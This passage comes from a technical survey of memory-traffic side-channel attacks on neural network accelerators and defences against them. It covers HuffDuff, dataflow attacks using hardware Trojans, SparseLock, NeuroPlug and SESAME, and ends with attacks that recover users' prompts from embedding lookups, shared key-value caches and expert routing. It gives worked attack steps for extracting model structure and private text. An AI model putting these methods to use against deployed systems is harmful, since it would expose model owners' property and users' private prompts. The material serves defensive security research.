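| Filter of 3 weights | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Filter of 5 weights | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Filter of 5 weights, second and fourth pruned | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The count in the middle is the number of weights that remain, which is three for both the first and the last filter, but their counts differ at the edges. The count becomes constant at position 2 for the 3-wide filter and at position 3 for both 5-wide filters. In general it becomes constant at position k + 1, so the attacker can calculate the filter width from that position, even if the owner has pruned some of the weights.

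The method would fail if the owner had pruned the outermost weights, because a 5-wide filter without its first and last weights gives the same counts as a 3-wide one. But a real layer has many filters, and the attacker sees their combined output. Suppose a layer has 64 filters of 3×3 weights, with 90% of the weights zero and half of the rest positive. For one colour channel, the filters' left-hand columns contain 192 weights. If pruning is random, the chance that none of them is positive is 0.95¹⁹², or about 1 in 19,000.

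DRAM transfers data in bursts, which makes non-zero values harder to count than in the example. In the same layer, a bright pixel in the middle of the image would produce about 29 positive outputs and one at the edge about 19. Either set might fit in a single 64-byte burst. An attacker could probably get a clearer signal from a whole column of bright pixels. On an image 32 pixels high, a column in the middle would produce about 830 positive outputs and one at the edge about 550, which would take 13 and 9 bursts at one byte per value.

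### Deeper layers and channel counts

The attacker can choose only the first layer's input, but the edge also affects later layers. A 3-wide filter spreads one bright pixel over three positions, and a second 3-wide filter spreads those over five. At stride 1, each filter of width 2k + 1 adds k to the position where the count becomes constant. An attacker who knows the first filter's width can subtract its effect to find the second's. In a test on a scaled version of LeNet, Shrivastava and Sarangi found that the third layer's count became constant at position 7, which would fit three successive 5-wide filters (1 + 2 + 2 + 2).

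The effect becomes weaker with depth. In VGG-16, each output of the seventh convolution depends on an area of the image 40 pixels wide. A CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide, so its edges influence every output of that layer. The attacker would then have to compare the whole pattern of counts with the patterns that different filters would produce. *SparseLock* reports the same trend in VGG-16, where Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an observation can determine an unknown quantity, fell from layer to layer.

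Filter width alone does not give the number of channels. Shrivastava and Sarangi report in *NeuroPlug* that HuffDuff also uses timing. Timing can reveal a feature map's original size if the accelerator compresses the map as it writes it, because the compression circuit must examine every value, including the zeros it leaves out. If the circuit examines 64 values per clock cycle, it takes 3,136 cycles to process a 56×56×64 feature map, regardless of how many values are zero. An attacker who knew the circuit's speed and the map's width could calculate the number of channels as 3,136 × 64 / 56² = 64.

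This calculation is sensitive to measurement error in wide layers. An error of up to 2% leaves three possible channel counts for a 64-channel layer (63, 64 or 65) but 21 for a 512-channel layer, though an attacker would probably still choose 512.

### How far the list shrinks

Shrivastava and Sarangi tested HuffDuff on pruned versions of VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the two networks Yang and colleagues had used. Both networks classified about 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after pruning. The attacker recorded 2,048 traces with different inputs, twice the number of pixel positions in a 32×32 image.

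| Network | Possible structures before the attack | Candidates after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 5.2 × 10⁹⁸ | typically 40 to 70 |
| ResNet-18 | 5.1 × 10⁹⁶ | typically 40 to 70 |

The length of the final list is more informative than the first column, which makes the attack look more impressive than it is. Spread over VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, 5.2 × 10⁹⁸ structures is about 39 million options per layer, most of which nobody would build. If 50 candidates remain, the attacker has an average of only 1.35 options per convolutional layer, which is close to what the 2018 attack achieved on dense networks with far fewer layers.

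An attacker could train 50 networks on small images with a modest amount of computation, but training as many on full-size photographs would take much more. An attacker designing adversarial inputs may not need to find the right candidate, since DeepSniffer's substitutes worked well despite their wrong dimensions, and HuffDuff's candidates should be closer to the original. However, DeepSniffer's victim was an unpruned network, and a pruned one might make different mistakes.

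Several earlier defences don't address this attack. NeurObfuscator disguises a layer by adding zeros, but Shrivastava and Sarangi point out that these don't change the number of non-zero values. The tool can also duplicate channels, which would raise the count, but the count would still become constant at the same position, so the filter width would remain visible. Encrypting the weights doesn't change how many outputs are zero. Path ORAM multiplies every access by the same factor, so an attacker could still compare the totals for different images.

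### Reuse on the chip

Weerasena and Mishra's attack on dataflow-based accelerators recovers a layer's dimensions from the regular pattern of data reuse, which depends on those dimensions. Much of the data in these accelerators moves directly between neighbouring arithmetic units, which appears to give an observer less information, so they argue that attacks on GPUs cannot be applied directly to these chips.

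The attack requires access to the inside of the chip. The attacker counts the weights, inputs and results that pass between the on-chip buffer and the arithmetic units, recording a total for each layer and a cycle-by-cycle count at the layer's start. The attacker uses DRAM traffic only for pooling layers and to find some of the layer boundaries. On accelerators that reconfigure themselves for each layer, the attacker can instead find the boundaries from the configuration messages.

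To interpret the counts, the attacker must know the number and arrangement of the arithmetic units, the bandwidth of their connections and the rule that assigns weights to the units. The attacker must also know the dimensions of the first layer's input.

One of the simulated designs is weight-stationary and has four arrays of 12 units. Each array works on a different filter, and each unit holds one weight. The accelerator loads only whole rows of a filter, so with 5×5 filters an array holds two rows, one from each of two channels, and leaves two units idle. When the filter moves one position to the right, the units pass most of the inputs to their neighbours. Each row then needs only one new input from the buffer, or two if the stride is 2.

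### Recovering AlexNet's second layer

The second layer of AlexNet has a 27×27×96 input. In 2018, two configurations fitted its memory traffic, one with 5×5 filters and one with 10×10 filters. On the weight-stationary design, the new attack finds the right one as follows:

1. The accelerator reads 614,400 weights, each of them once. Dividing by 96 channels gives F² × K = 6,400. Weerasena and Mishra list nine combinations of filter width and filter number: (2, 1,600), (4, 400), (5, 256), (8, 100), (10, 64), (16, 25), (20, 16), (40, 4) and (80, 1).
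2. In the first cycle, the buffer sends out 40 weights and 10 inputs. All the arrays share the same inputs, so 40/10 = 4 arrays are active, with 10 weights each. Whole filter rows have to fill those 10 places, which rules out widths 4 and 8.
3. In the second cycle, the buffer sends only two new inputs. The stride is this number divided by the number of filter rows in an array. For width 5 there are two rows, so the stride is 1. For width 2 there would be room for six, giving a stride of 2/6, which is impossible. For width 10 and above there is one row, and the stride would be 2.
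4. After 27 cycles, the buffer again sends 10 inputs at once, because the accelerator has finished a row of the output and starts the next. The output is therefore 27 wide.
5. The convolution formula gives the padding. For width 5 it is 2. For each of the remaining widths it is a fraction, such as 17.5 for width 10.

Only the 5×5 filter is left. A final check compares the 44,789,760 partial sums the accelerator writes to the buffer with the 44,603,136 it reads back to continue adding to them. The difference, 186,624, is the number of finished outputs, and it equals 27 × 27 × 256.

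(The list in step 1 omits a 1×1 filter with 6,400 output channels, but step 3 would rule it out.)

Most of these steps are unnecessary once the attacker knows the output width. The number of finished outputs gives K = 186,624/27² = 256, and the weights give F² = 6,400/256 = 25. Seeing a complete row of the unpooled output removes the ambiguity of the 2018 attack. The attacker needs cycle-by-cycle counts for only the first 28 of the layer's 11.2 million cycles.

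Output-stationary designs leak the filter width even more directly. The accelerator sends out one weight per cycle. For AlexNet's first layer, which has three input channels, the first output is complete after 363 cycles. So F² × 3 = 363, where F is the filter width, and F = 11. With a stride of 4, the accelerator reads the second weight four places after the first, because this order lets the units reuse the most inputs. The attacker learns the stride from the difference between the two addresses.

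Weerasena and Mishra suggest storing the weights in random order to prevent this last step, but in this example random ordering would not hide the stride. The number of weight reads also depends on how many pieces the accelerator divides the output into. With a filter width of 11, only an output 55 wide with 96 channels matches both the 2,927,232 weight reads and the 290,400 output writes. An input 227 wide produces an output 55 wide only with a stride of 4, unless the padding is wider than the filter.

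### Recovering a pooling layer

AlexNet pools the first layer's 55×55×96 output on the chip and writes 69,984 values to DRAM. Dividing by 96 gives 729 values per channel, so the pooled map is 27 wide. The attacker tries pooling windows from the smallest upwards, and for each window starts with the longest stride:

- 2×2, stride 2: (55 − 2)/2 + 1 = 27.5
- 2×2, stride 1: 54
- 3×3, stride 3: 18.3
- 3×3, stride 2: 27

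The search stops at the correct window, 3×3 with stride 2. A 29×29 window with stride 1 would also give 27, but the method assumes that designers use small windows, strides greater than 1 and no padding.

It also assumes that the sizes divide exactly. The usual formula rounds down, so a 2×2 window with stride 2 also gives 27, and the search would stop there with the wrong answer. The same happens in AlexNet's other two pooling layers. Rounding down also makes a padding of 1 possible in the first convolution, where the true padding is 0. An attacker who allowed for rounding would therefore have 2⁴ = 16 candidate structures for AlexNet. They would all have the same filters and channel counts, so the attacker might not care which was right.

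### One structure for each network

Weerasena and Mishra tested the attack on four networks, using weight-stationary and output-stationary accelerators in three sizes each. The deepest network was YOLOv2, which detects objects in images.

| Network | Convolutional / pooling / fully connected layers | Candidates, 2018 attack | Candidates, dataflow attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 3 / 2 / 2 | 6 | 1 |
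| AlexNet | 5 / 3 / 3 | 24 | 1 |
| VGG-16 | 13 / 5 / 3 | not given | 1 |
| YOLOv2 | 23 / 5 / 0 | not given | 1 |

The attack found the correct structure on all six designs. Each experiment was repeated ten times, but if the counts contain no noise, the repeats add little evidence because the same network produces the same counts every time.

These results are not directly comparable with those from 2018, because the 2018 attacker stayed outside the chip, while this one counts every value that enters the arithmetic units and knows how the chip assigns work to them. The new results show that a dataflow design offers no protection against an attacker with that access, but not that an observer on the memory bus could reduce 24 candidates to one.

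The simulated connections also had enough bandwidth to deliver all the data for a cycle at once. Weerasena and Mishra explain how the attacker could correct for slower connections. If only 10 weights could arrive per cycle, the first 40 would take four cycles, and the first results would appear three cycles late.

Sparse layers are a more basic obstacle, because the number of weight reads would no longer equal F² × C × K. Weerasena and Mishra say that their attack can't be directly applied to such layers, and give SqueezeNet as an example. SqueezeNet is small, not sparse, but its branches and bypass paths would cause another difficulty, because their algorithm assumes each layer's input is the output of the layer before it.

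### Access to the chip and tests on hardware

HuffDuff's attacker can stay outside the chip but has to feed it specially designed images and observe small changes in its memory traffic. This would be easiest for someone who owns the device. The threat model in *SparseLock* also includes a malicious operating system or hypervisor.

The dataflow attack works with ordinary images, but getting the counts is much harder. Weerasena and Mishra propose collecting them with a small hardware Trojan, microscopic probes on the chip's internal wires, or compromised firmware that reads the accelerator's performance counters. They note that other researchers have used optical probing to extract a decryption key from a 28 nm chip. Following several wide connections cycle by cycle would probably be harder.

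An attacker who can read those wires may not need to count anything. Accelerators that encrypt their memory decrypt the data before the arithmetic units use it, so the weights would pass over the wires unencrypted. The counts are more useful to an attacker who can't see the values, such as one with access only to performance counters. A Trojan that only counts would also be smaller than one that copies the weights, and would have far less data to send out.

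Shrivastava and Sarangi generated their traces with an accelerator model and a DRAM simulator. Weerasena and Mishra went slightly further by building two of their weight-stationary designs on an FPGA. The larger had 48 arithmetic units, and each had a 256-byte buffer, a tiny fraction of the usual size. They inserted two counting Trojans themselves and recovered all four networks correctly. This confirms that the counts in a working circuit match the simulation, but an attacker would still have to get the Trojans into someone else's chip. Nobody appears to have demonstrated either attack on a commercial accelerator.

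## 2023–2024: hiding traffic volume and timing

An accelerator that hides its memory addresses still reveals how much data it moves and how long it takes. Even oblivious RAM does not hide differences in total traffic between layers, and an attacker can use those differences to rule out many candidate network structures.

Suppose an observer can find the layer boundaries from the timing and count the 43,264 bytes that AlexNet's second layer writes, but can't interpret any address. If the output is square, its area must divide 43,264, which leaves ten possible widths. The three largest are unlikely because they exceed the width of the layer's input, which is 27. Excluding them and assuming that the number of channels is a power of two leaves only 13×13×256 and 26×26×64. The 2018 attack, which used a full memory trace, narrowed the output to the same two shapes.

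### Count, distance, time and volume

In *NeuroPlug* (2024), Shrivastava and Sarangi divide what an observer can learn from memory traffic into four measures:

- count: how many times the accelerator reads the same byte
- distance: how many bytes it transfers between writing a value and reading it back
- time: how long a layer or a group of accesses takes
- volume: how many bytes the accelerator moves in total

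They know of no fundamentally different fifth measure, and argue that every known attack through memory traffic uses some combination of these. The main attacks in the earlier sections use them as follows:

| Attack | Count | Distance | Time | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 structure attack | | yes | yes | yes |
| 2018 weight attack | | | | yes |
| DeepSniffer | | yes, measured in kernels | yes | yes |
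| Bandwidth attack of Banerjee and colleagues | | | yes | yes |
| HuffDuff | | yes | yes | yes |
| Memory Trojan's search for the image | | | | yes, as a ratio of reads to writes |

Weerasena and Mishra's dataflow attack relies mainly on counts collected inside the chip, where a defence on the memory bus has no effect.

Time reveals the least detail of the four on most accelerators. Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker can usually measure only coarse patterns, such as the number of cycles a whole layer takes, because the arithmetic units work in parallel and follow a fixed schedule. Time can reveal more on sparse designs, which skip multiplications by zero. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack that used the running time of such networks to predict how they classified an input.

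### Padding layers to the same size

The simplest way to hide volume is to add dummy data until different layers look the same. AlexNet's second layer writes 43,264 bytes and its third writes 64,896, at one byte per value. If the accelerator pads both to 65,536 bytes, the observer can't tell them apart by write volume. Padding increases the second layer's writes by 51% and the third's by 1%.

The first layer writes 69,984 bytes, which does not fit, so the accelerator would need a second unit of 65,536 bytes. Smaller units waste less but show more of the differences between layers:

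| AlexNet layer | Bytes written | Units of 65,536 | Units of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69,984 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 43,264 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 64,896 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 64,896 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 9,216 | 1 | 1 |
| Extra writes in total | | 56% | 10% |

In this example, padding all five outputs to the size of the largest, 69,984 bytes, would add less overhead (39%) and remove every difference in the volume of writes.

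The weights are much harder to pad. AlexNet's largest fully connected layer has 37.7 million weights. If the accelerator padded each of the eight layers to that size, it would read nearly five times as much weight data as the network contains.

### Random noise and fixed shapes

A designer could instead add a random amount of dummy data in each run. Suppose the accelerator adds between 0 and 44,544 bytes to the second layer's output, for an average of 22,272 bytes, the same amount that padding to 65,536 bytes adds. An attacker who knows this average can subtract it from the mean of many recorded runs to estimate the true size. The typical error is about 1,290 bytes after 100 runs and 129 bytes after 10,000, which is less than one 13×13 channel. With fixed padding, the attacker sees 65,536 bytes in every run, so recording more runs doesn't improve the estimate.

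Cryptographers faced the same choice when they tried to hide how long a computer takes to use a secret key. Kocher, in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, explains that the number of measurements an attacker needs grows roughly with the square of the noise. In his example, 1,000 measurements are enough when the timing has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Adding a random delay with a standard deviation of one second raises that to about 10 million, but the average delay would have to be several seconds. Making every operation take the same time avoids the problem, but each then takes as long as the slowest.

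*SESAME* applies the fixed approach to an accelerator's traffic, using the method that Banerjee and colleagues tested against their bandwidth attack. It sends equal requests at equal intervals and fills the gaps with fake ones. To keep the intervals equal, the compiler pads the data to a whole number of bursts and arranges it so no burst crosses from one DRAM row to the next, which would take longer. The compiler also rearranges loads that would compete for the same memory bank. The hardware shapes reads and writes separately.

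The attacker in the *SESAME* tests could no longer see when writes ended and had to guess the boundaries from layer times measured in advance. This gave about 130 possible boundaries for AlexNet, of which four were real, and about 100,000 for VGG-16, of which 11 were real. The full set of defences caused a slowdown of 4% to 35%, depending on whether the model, the input or both were secret and whether several customers shared the chip at once.

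Constant traffic does not hide how long the whole inference takes. At 200 MB/s, the accelerator needs at least 0.69 seconds to read VGG-16's 138 million weights at one byte each, so an observer could easily tell VGG-16 from a small network. *SESAME* addresses this by allocating time on the accelerator in steps that the model's owner chooses. Larger steps reveal less but leave the accelerator idle for longer.

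### SparseLock: hiding compressed sizes in equal bins

HuffDuff, the 2023 attack on pruned networks, relies on changes in the number of non-zero outputs. *SparseLock*, Shrivastava and Sarangi's 2023 design, hides that number by making all transfers the same size.

The accelerator compresses each tile of a feature map or weight array, encrypts it and places it in a bin, a fixed-size contiguous block of memory (60 KB in the tests). It keeps adding tiles until the next one does not fit, then fills the rest of the bin with encrypted padding and writes the whole bin to DRAM. When it needs one tile, it reads the entire bin. An on-chip table of 3.5 to 5 KB records where each tile is.

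For example, four tiles might compress to 25, 30, 20 and 35 KB. The first two share one 60 KB bin and the last two share another, with 5 KB of padding in each bin. For another image, the sizes might be 22, 33, 18 and 37 KB, but the observer would again see two 60 KB bins. Small changes in the number of non-zero values usually don't affect what the observer sees.

To disguise layer boundaries, *SparseLock* also keeps part of each layer's output on the chip, as DNNCloak does. The next layer then reads only part of its input from DRAM, which removes some of the reads after writes that mark a boundary.

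Shrivastava and Sarangi base their security argument partly on the difficulty of working out which tiles are in a bin, which they relate to a problem with no known fast general solution. This is not very reassuring, because an attacker who wants the network's structure needs the layer sizes, not the contents of each bin. Their tests, in which HuffDuff could not recover the structure of a protected VGG-16, are better evidence. The Fisher information about the filter size was within 6.8% of the value for random data. They conclude that the attacker must again search the original 5.2 × 10⁹⁸ possibilities.

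That conclusion assumes that the number of bins reveals nothing. Whether this is true depends on the size of the feature maps. If their VGG-16 processed 32×32 images, as is usual for CIFAR-10, its largest feature map has 65,536 values, and most of the others would fit in a single bin even without compression. With 224×224 images, the first convolution writes 3.2 million values. Uncompressed at one byte each, these would fill 54 bins, and an attacker could infer the size from that count to within 2%. Compression makes this estimate much less certain, but an attacker might know roughly how well such feature maps compress.

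An attacker who can choose the images might also get around the rounding. If a feature map compresses to between 59 and 61 KB depending on the image, some images need one bin and others need two. A small increase in the number of non-zero values would make more images need two. The average number of bins over many images could therefore reveal changes in size much smaller than 60 KB. Shrivastava and Sarangi did not test this.

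In simulation, *SparseLock* made pruned networks run 1.7 times as fast as on the unprotected accelerator. The speedup comes from better compression, which made them 2.5 times as fast without the protection. Adding the protection made inference take about 47% longer.

### NeuroPlug: one sequence of equal blocks

The same researchers designed *NeuroPlug* after concluding that an attacker could remove the noise in earlier defences. Their attack combined three methods, including averaging many runs and obtaining constants built into the hardware from an insider. In one example, the attacker averages the traffic, then subtracts the 22,400 units of dummy traffic that the design always adds. Assuming that the attacker knows this constant follows Kerckhoffs's principle, which requires a system to remain secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

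The third method uses knowledge of typical networks. In DNNCloak, for example, a sublayer reads an earlier sublayer's output and writes it back unchanged. The attacker can recognise this dummy traffic because the encrypted contents at those addresses stay the same. Counter-mode encryption with a new version number for each write, as in *MgX*, would prevent this particular comparison.

Shrivastava and Sarangi report that the three methods broke six earlier defences, including those of Liu and colleagues and of Che and Wang, with at most 60,000 runs. They estimate that this would take 8 to 10 hours on a real chip. The six do not include *SparseLock*, and whether the methods would also break it remains untested. The paper states that no defence against HuffDuff is known, although *SparseLock* was designed as one.

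Their answer is to make the observed traffic depend on an unknown multiplier as well as unknown noise:

Y = CX + N

Here X is the layer's true volume and Y is the volume the observer sees. C is the fraction that remains after compression, and N is the added dummy data or empty space. Averaging helps the observer find N but not C, because C depends on the data and the network and isn't fixed in the hardware. The fixed part of N and the settings that determine its random part are part of the encrypted model, so an insider at the chip maker can't reveal them.

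The accelerator processes a layer in these steps:

1. It divides the feature map into tiles and groups those at the same position across all channels.
2. It puts the groups in a single sequence, from left to right along each row and then down to the next row. The path through the tiles is a space-filling curve, a line that passes through every part of a space.
3. It compresses consecutive tiles and packs them into equal-sized bins. Unlike *SparseLock*, it can split a tile between two bins. It also leaves a random amount of space empty.
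4. It encrypts the bins and writes them to DRAM in the order in which the next layer will read them.
5. It spends the same time on every bin, enough to process the largest number of tiles that the design allows in one.

Following the curve lets the accelerator read and write each feature map once, from beginning to end, so repeated reads no longer reveal the number of channels. The observer sees equal-sized blocks at a steady rate that does not change at the end of a layer.

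Convolutions complicate this because the filters also need pixels from neighbouring tiles. The accelerator keeps these border pixels in a small buffer, or writes them out as another sequence if the buffer is full.

When neither the inputs nor the weights fit on the chip, the accelerator must read the weights once for each part of the input, and an attacker can infer the input's size from the number of repetitions. *NeuroPlug* stores several copies of the weights in sequence, so that repeated reads go to different addresses. To save memory, the owner can use fewer copies and keep the number secret.

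The first layer needs extra protection because the attacker may know the input and could work out how well it compresses. The accelerator therefore mixes dummy data into the tiles before compressing them.

Some reads after writes remain visible because the threat model lets the attacker see addresses. *NeuroPlug* can split or fuse layers to make these reads less informative. Skip connections are harder to hide because the accelerator must reread an earlier output. The researchers acknowledge that an observer would notice the reread, but expect the source of the connection to be difficult to identify.

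Equal bins would also make the memory Trojan less reliable. Without compression, VGG-16's last layer would read 70 bins and write one, while the first layer of the next inference would read four and write 54. The read/write ratio would fall by a factor of about 945 instead of 86,000. That is below the Trojan's threshold of 2,000, though an attacker could lower the threshold.

### How many structures remain

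Compression greatly widens the range of sizes an observer has to consider. A 112×112×64 feature map has 802,816 values. Uncompressed, at one byte per value, it fills 14 bins of 60,000 bytes, and an observer can infer that its size is between 780,001 and 840,000 bytes. If it compresses by a factor of four, the observer sees only four bins. Shrivastava and Sarangi found compression factors from 1.5 to 40 in nine public networks, so four bins could hold a feature map with an uncompressed size anywhere from 270,000 to 9.6 million bytes, even before the accelerator adds noise.

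To count the remaining possibilities, they rearrange the equation as

X = (Y − α) × 1/β

where α is the fixed noise and β the layer's compression fraction. Given what the attacker believes about α and β, the calculation produces a probability for every possible X. It uses the Mellin transform, which takes a probability density f(x) to

M(s) = ∫₀^∞ x^(s−1) f(x) dx

The transform of a product of two independent quantities is the product of their transforms, which makes the distribution of X easier to find. The attacker's best strategy is to try the values of X from most to least probable, so the number of guesses is the true value's position in that order. The attacker can check only a complete network, by training it, so the size of the search is the product of these numbers across the layers.

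The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows where each layer begins and ends, and considers only sizes divisible by a square number greater than 1. The second restriction still leaves about 39% of all whole numbers.

The search space was about 10²⁶ for AlexNet, 10⁷⁰ for VGG-16 and 10¹⁹⁶ for ResNet-18. With the same noise but no compression, it was only 10²⁶ for VGG-16, so compression enlarged it by a factor of 10⁴⁴. These figures are not comparable with the 10⁹⁸ for *SparseLock*, which was calculated by treating all the original possibilities as equally good guesses.

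The ResNet-18 figure looks too high. It works out to about 6 billion guesses per layer across 20 convolutional layers, but the largest feature map has only 802,816 values. Even an attacker who overestimated that size by a factor of 40 would make only about 32 million guesses. Either the calculation counts more than one unknown quantity per layer, or the figure is wrong.

The correlation between the traffic and the network gives a more direct comparison, and a lower value means less leakage. Both papers test the defences against the 2018 structure attack and report identical results for the two older defences, so the table combines their figures.

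| Defence | Correlation, traffic volume | Correlation, distance |
|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 0.959 | 0.807 |
| DNNCloak | 0.923 | 0.781 |
| *SparseLock* | 0.566 | 0.400 |
| *NeuroPlug* | 0.243 | 0.289 |
| Random data | 0.211 | 0.298 |

*NeuroPlug* is close to random data on both measures, but *SparseLock* still leaks some information about dense networks. The Fisher information scores are less coherent. For traffic volume, DNNCloak scores 0.038 and random data 0.123, which would mean that DNNCloak leaks less than data unrelated to the network.

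Shrivastava and Sarangi also trained the nine best structures that an attacker could recover from *NeuroPlug*. The trained networks classified only 10% to 20% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. An attacker would do far better with an ordinary public network, so the trace was not useful.

### Speed and chip area

In simulation, DNNCloak was about 15% slower than *NeuroPlug*, and the alterations from NeurObfuscator were on average 1.8 times slower. Shrivastava and Sarangi describe *NeuroPlug*'s slowdown as minimal relative to an unprotected accelerator that did not compress its data. Compression alone made that accelerator 2.52 times as fast, so *NeuroPlug* loses roughly all the speed gained from compression. *SparseLock* keeps more of that speed, but how much faster it is than DNNCloak is uncertain because the paper gives both 47% and a factor of 1.7.

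*NeuroPlug*'s additional circuits, including buffers, take up 1.58 mm² in a 28 nm process and use 130 milliwatts. The paper describes this as modest, but the added area is 29% of that of the 5.5 mm² accelerator used for comparison. *SparseLock* needs only 0.048 mm², apparently not counting buffers. Its listed power of 6.36 microwatts is about 20,000 times lower than *NeuroPlug*'s for circuits that do much the same work, so the unit is probably a misprint.

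### Work since 2024

Nobody appears to have published an attack on *SparseLock* or *NeuroPlug*. This is weak evidence that they are secure, because neither is available in a commercial chip and their designers did the testing. Both evaluations used image classifiers. Shrivastava and Sarangi say *NeuroPlug* would also work for language models, but give no results for them.

Later designs have continued to use both noise and fixed patterns. *CloakLM* (2026) protects language models on GPUs partly by adding harmless reads and writes on PCIe, the connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer. It also changes how the software arranges the model in memory, because neighbouring addresses normally hold consecutive layers. The designers report no measurable effect on inference speed because inference uses little of the connection's capacity. If the noise is independent of the model's own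 traffic, an attacker who observes many similar requests could probably average much of it away. Even then, the extra traffic slows down an attacker trying to copy the memory.

*TENNOR* (2026) instead changes the computation so that memory accesses inside the network do not depend on the data values. It runs in a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor, not on an accelerator, and assumes an attacker who can observe individual cache lines. It does not hide which input features are non-zero. The paper discusses an additional step that would, but its reported running times do not include that step.

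## Language models: when memory accesses depend on the input

Most of the attacks on image classifiers were meant to recover the network's structure. The developers of many language models have published both the structure and the weights, so an attacker who observes one of these models wants the user's prompt and the model's reply instead.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nearly all of them are transformers, a type of layered neural network. Each layer has an attention step, which relates a token to the earlier ones, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Inference has two phases. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt together and produces the first token of the reply. In the decode phase, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, feeding each one back in as input.

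In the simplest design, every token passes through the same weights in the same order, so most of the memory trace does not depend on the text. The exceptions are accesses to the table where the model looks up each token and to the store of results from earlier tokens. In designs that skip part of the network to save computation, the trace can also depend on which parts are skipped.

### Embedding tables

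A language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. If W is the table of embeddings and the i-th token has the number tᵢ in the vocabulary, the model reads row tᵢ of the table:

Eᵢ = W[tᵢ]

An observer who knows where the embedding table starts can calculate the token from the address. In Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, a row has 4,096 values of two bytes each, so reading it takes 128 bursts of 64 bytes. The address of any one of these bursts identifies the token.

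*I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) exploited these lookups through the cache of an ordinary CPU. The spy program needed no special privileges, but it had to share the model file in memory with the victim. The attack also works if a GPU runs the rest of the model, because common programs for running models locally run the embedding step on the CPU.

The average edit distance from the original text was 5.2% for recovered replies and 17.3% for recovered prompts. Prompts are harder to recover because the processor looks up their tokens in parallel, which scrambles their order. Gao and colleagues trained a second language model to restore the order, using the recovered reply as context.

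*Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes another attack through the CPU cache, but this one does not need shared memory. It targets the software that turns a model's output tokens back into text. Different tokens can leave similar traces, so the attack assigns an arbitrary symbol to each group of similar traces and trains a language model to translate the sequence of symbols into text.

### The store of keys and values

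The attention step uses two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. To avoid recalculating them, the model keeps them in memory in a key-value cache, which grows with each token. In Llama-2-7b, which has 32 layers, each token adds

2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 524,288 bytes

The model normally reads the whole cache at each step, regardless of the text. The accesses therefore reveal the number of tokens in the prompt and the reply, but not the tokens themselves. These counts could still be sensitive if, for example, a service gives short answers to some questions and long ones to others. A design that read only the most relevant earlier tokens would leak more, because the entries it read would depend on the text.

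Other attacks on the cache use different evidence. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists one that reconstructs prompts from cached values after the model has moved them to memory that an untrusted host can read. Encrypting the values should prevent that. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks on services that share one cache between customers. Such a service answers sooner when a prompt begins the same way as one it has already processed, so an attacker can test guesses about other customers' prompts by timing the replies. A service can avoid this by giving each customer a separate cache.

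### How much a choice of experts could reveal

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers have several feed-forward networks, called experts. A small network called the router chooses a few of them for each token, and the accelerator needs to read only the chosen experts' weights. An observer who watches memory accesses and knows where each expert is stored can tell which experts were chosen.

Suppose the router chooses 2 of 8 experts. There are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible pairs, and log₂ 28 is about 4.8, so one choice can reveal at most 4.8 bits. Over 32 layers the limit is about 154 bits per token. For L layers with n experts each, of which the router chooses k, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, give the general limit as

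H ≤ L × log₂ C(n, k)

where H is the information in bits and C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k experts from n. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that chooses 4 of 32 experts in 24 layers, this gives 363 bits.

The real figure is much lower, because routers select some combinations more often than others. With the frequencies Nuriyev and Kulp measured, the total for gpt-oss-20b falls to 206 bits. Even this is too high, because it treats the layers as independent. The choices in layers 1 to 7 were strongly related, so an observer who has seen the choices in one of those layers learns less from the next.

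The text sets a tighter limit. The same text produces essentially the same choices, so the choices cannot contain more information than the text. In the 2-of-8 example, if the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, a text contains at most 15 bits per token, so at least 90% of the 154 bits must be unused or redundant. Because of this redundancy, an attacker can miss many of the choices and still have enough evidence to identify a token.

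Batching reduces the leak much more. Suppose a service processes 64 tokens from different users together, and each expert is equally likely to be chosen. The chance that a particular expert is idle is (6/8)⁶⁴, or about 1 in 100 million, so the accelerator almost always reads all eight. An observer might still measure how many tokens each expert processes. There are at most C(135, 7) ways to divide the work among eight experts, so these counts reveal at most about 37 bits per layer, or less than 0.6 bits per token instead of 4.8. The observer would also have to work out which user each token came from.

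### MoEcho

Ding and colleagues attacked mixture-of-experts models on an AMD Threadripper CPU and an Nvidia A6000 GPU. Their main victim was DeepSeek-V2 Lite, an open model that chooses 6 of 64 experts in each of 26 layers. The attacker is another program or customer on the same machine and does not probe the memory bus.

During prefill, the model sorts the prompt's tokens by expert and runs the experts one after another, so the attacker can see only how many tokens each expert receives. During decoding, the model handles one token at a time, and the attacker can see which experts process it. Ding and colleagues found a signal for each phase on each device:

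| Hardware | Signal | Information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | Use of the shared caches, which shows how long each expert runs | Tokens per expert | Correlation 0.90 |
| CPU | Which experts' memory pages the victim has recently loaded | Experts for each token | 99.2% |
| GPU | Performance counters, which show the number of threads | Tokens per expert | Correlation 0.99 |
| GPU | Recently used address translations | Experts for each token | 94.3% |

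The second and fourth signals are memory access patterns, while the other two measure the amount of work. The GPU's address translations are a coarse signal because each entry covers 32 MB and neighbouring experts share entries. In one example, the model used experts 60, 62 and 63, and the attacker wrongly concluded that it had also used 61.

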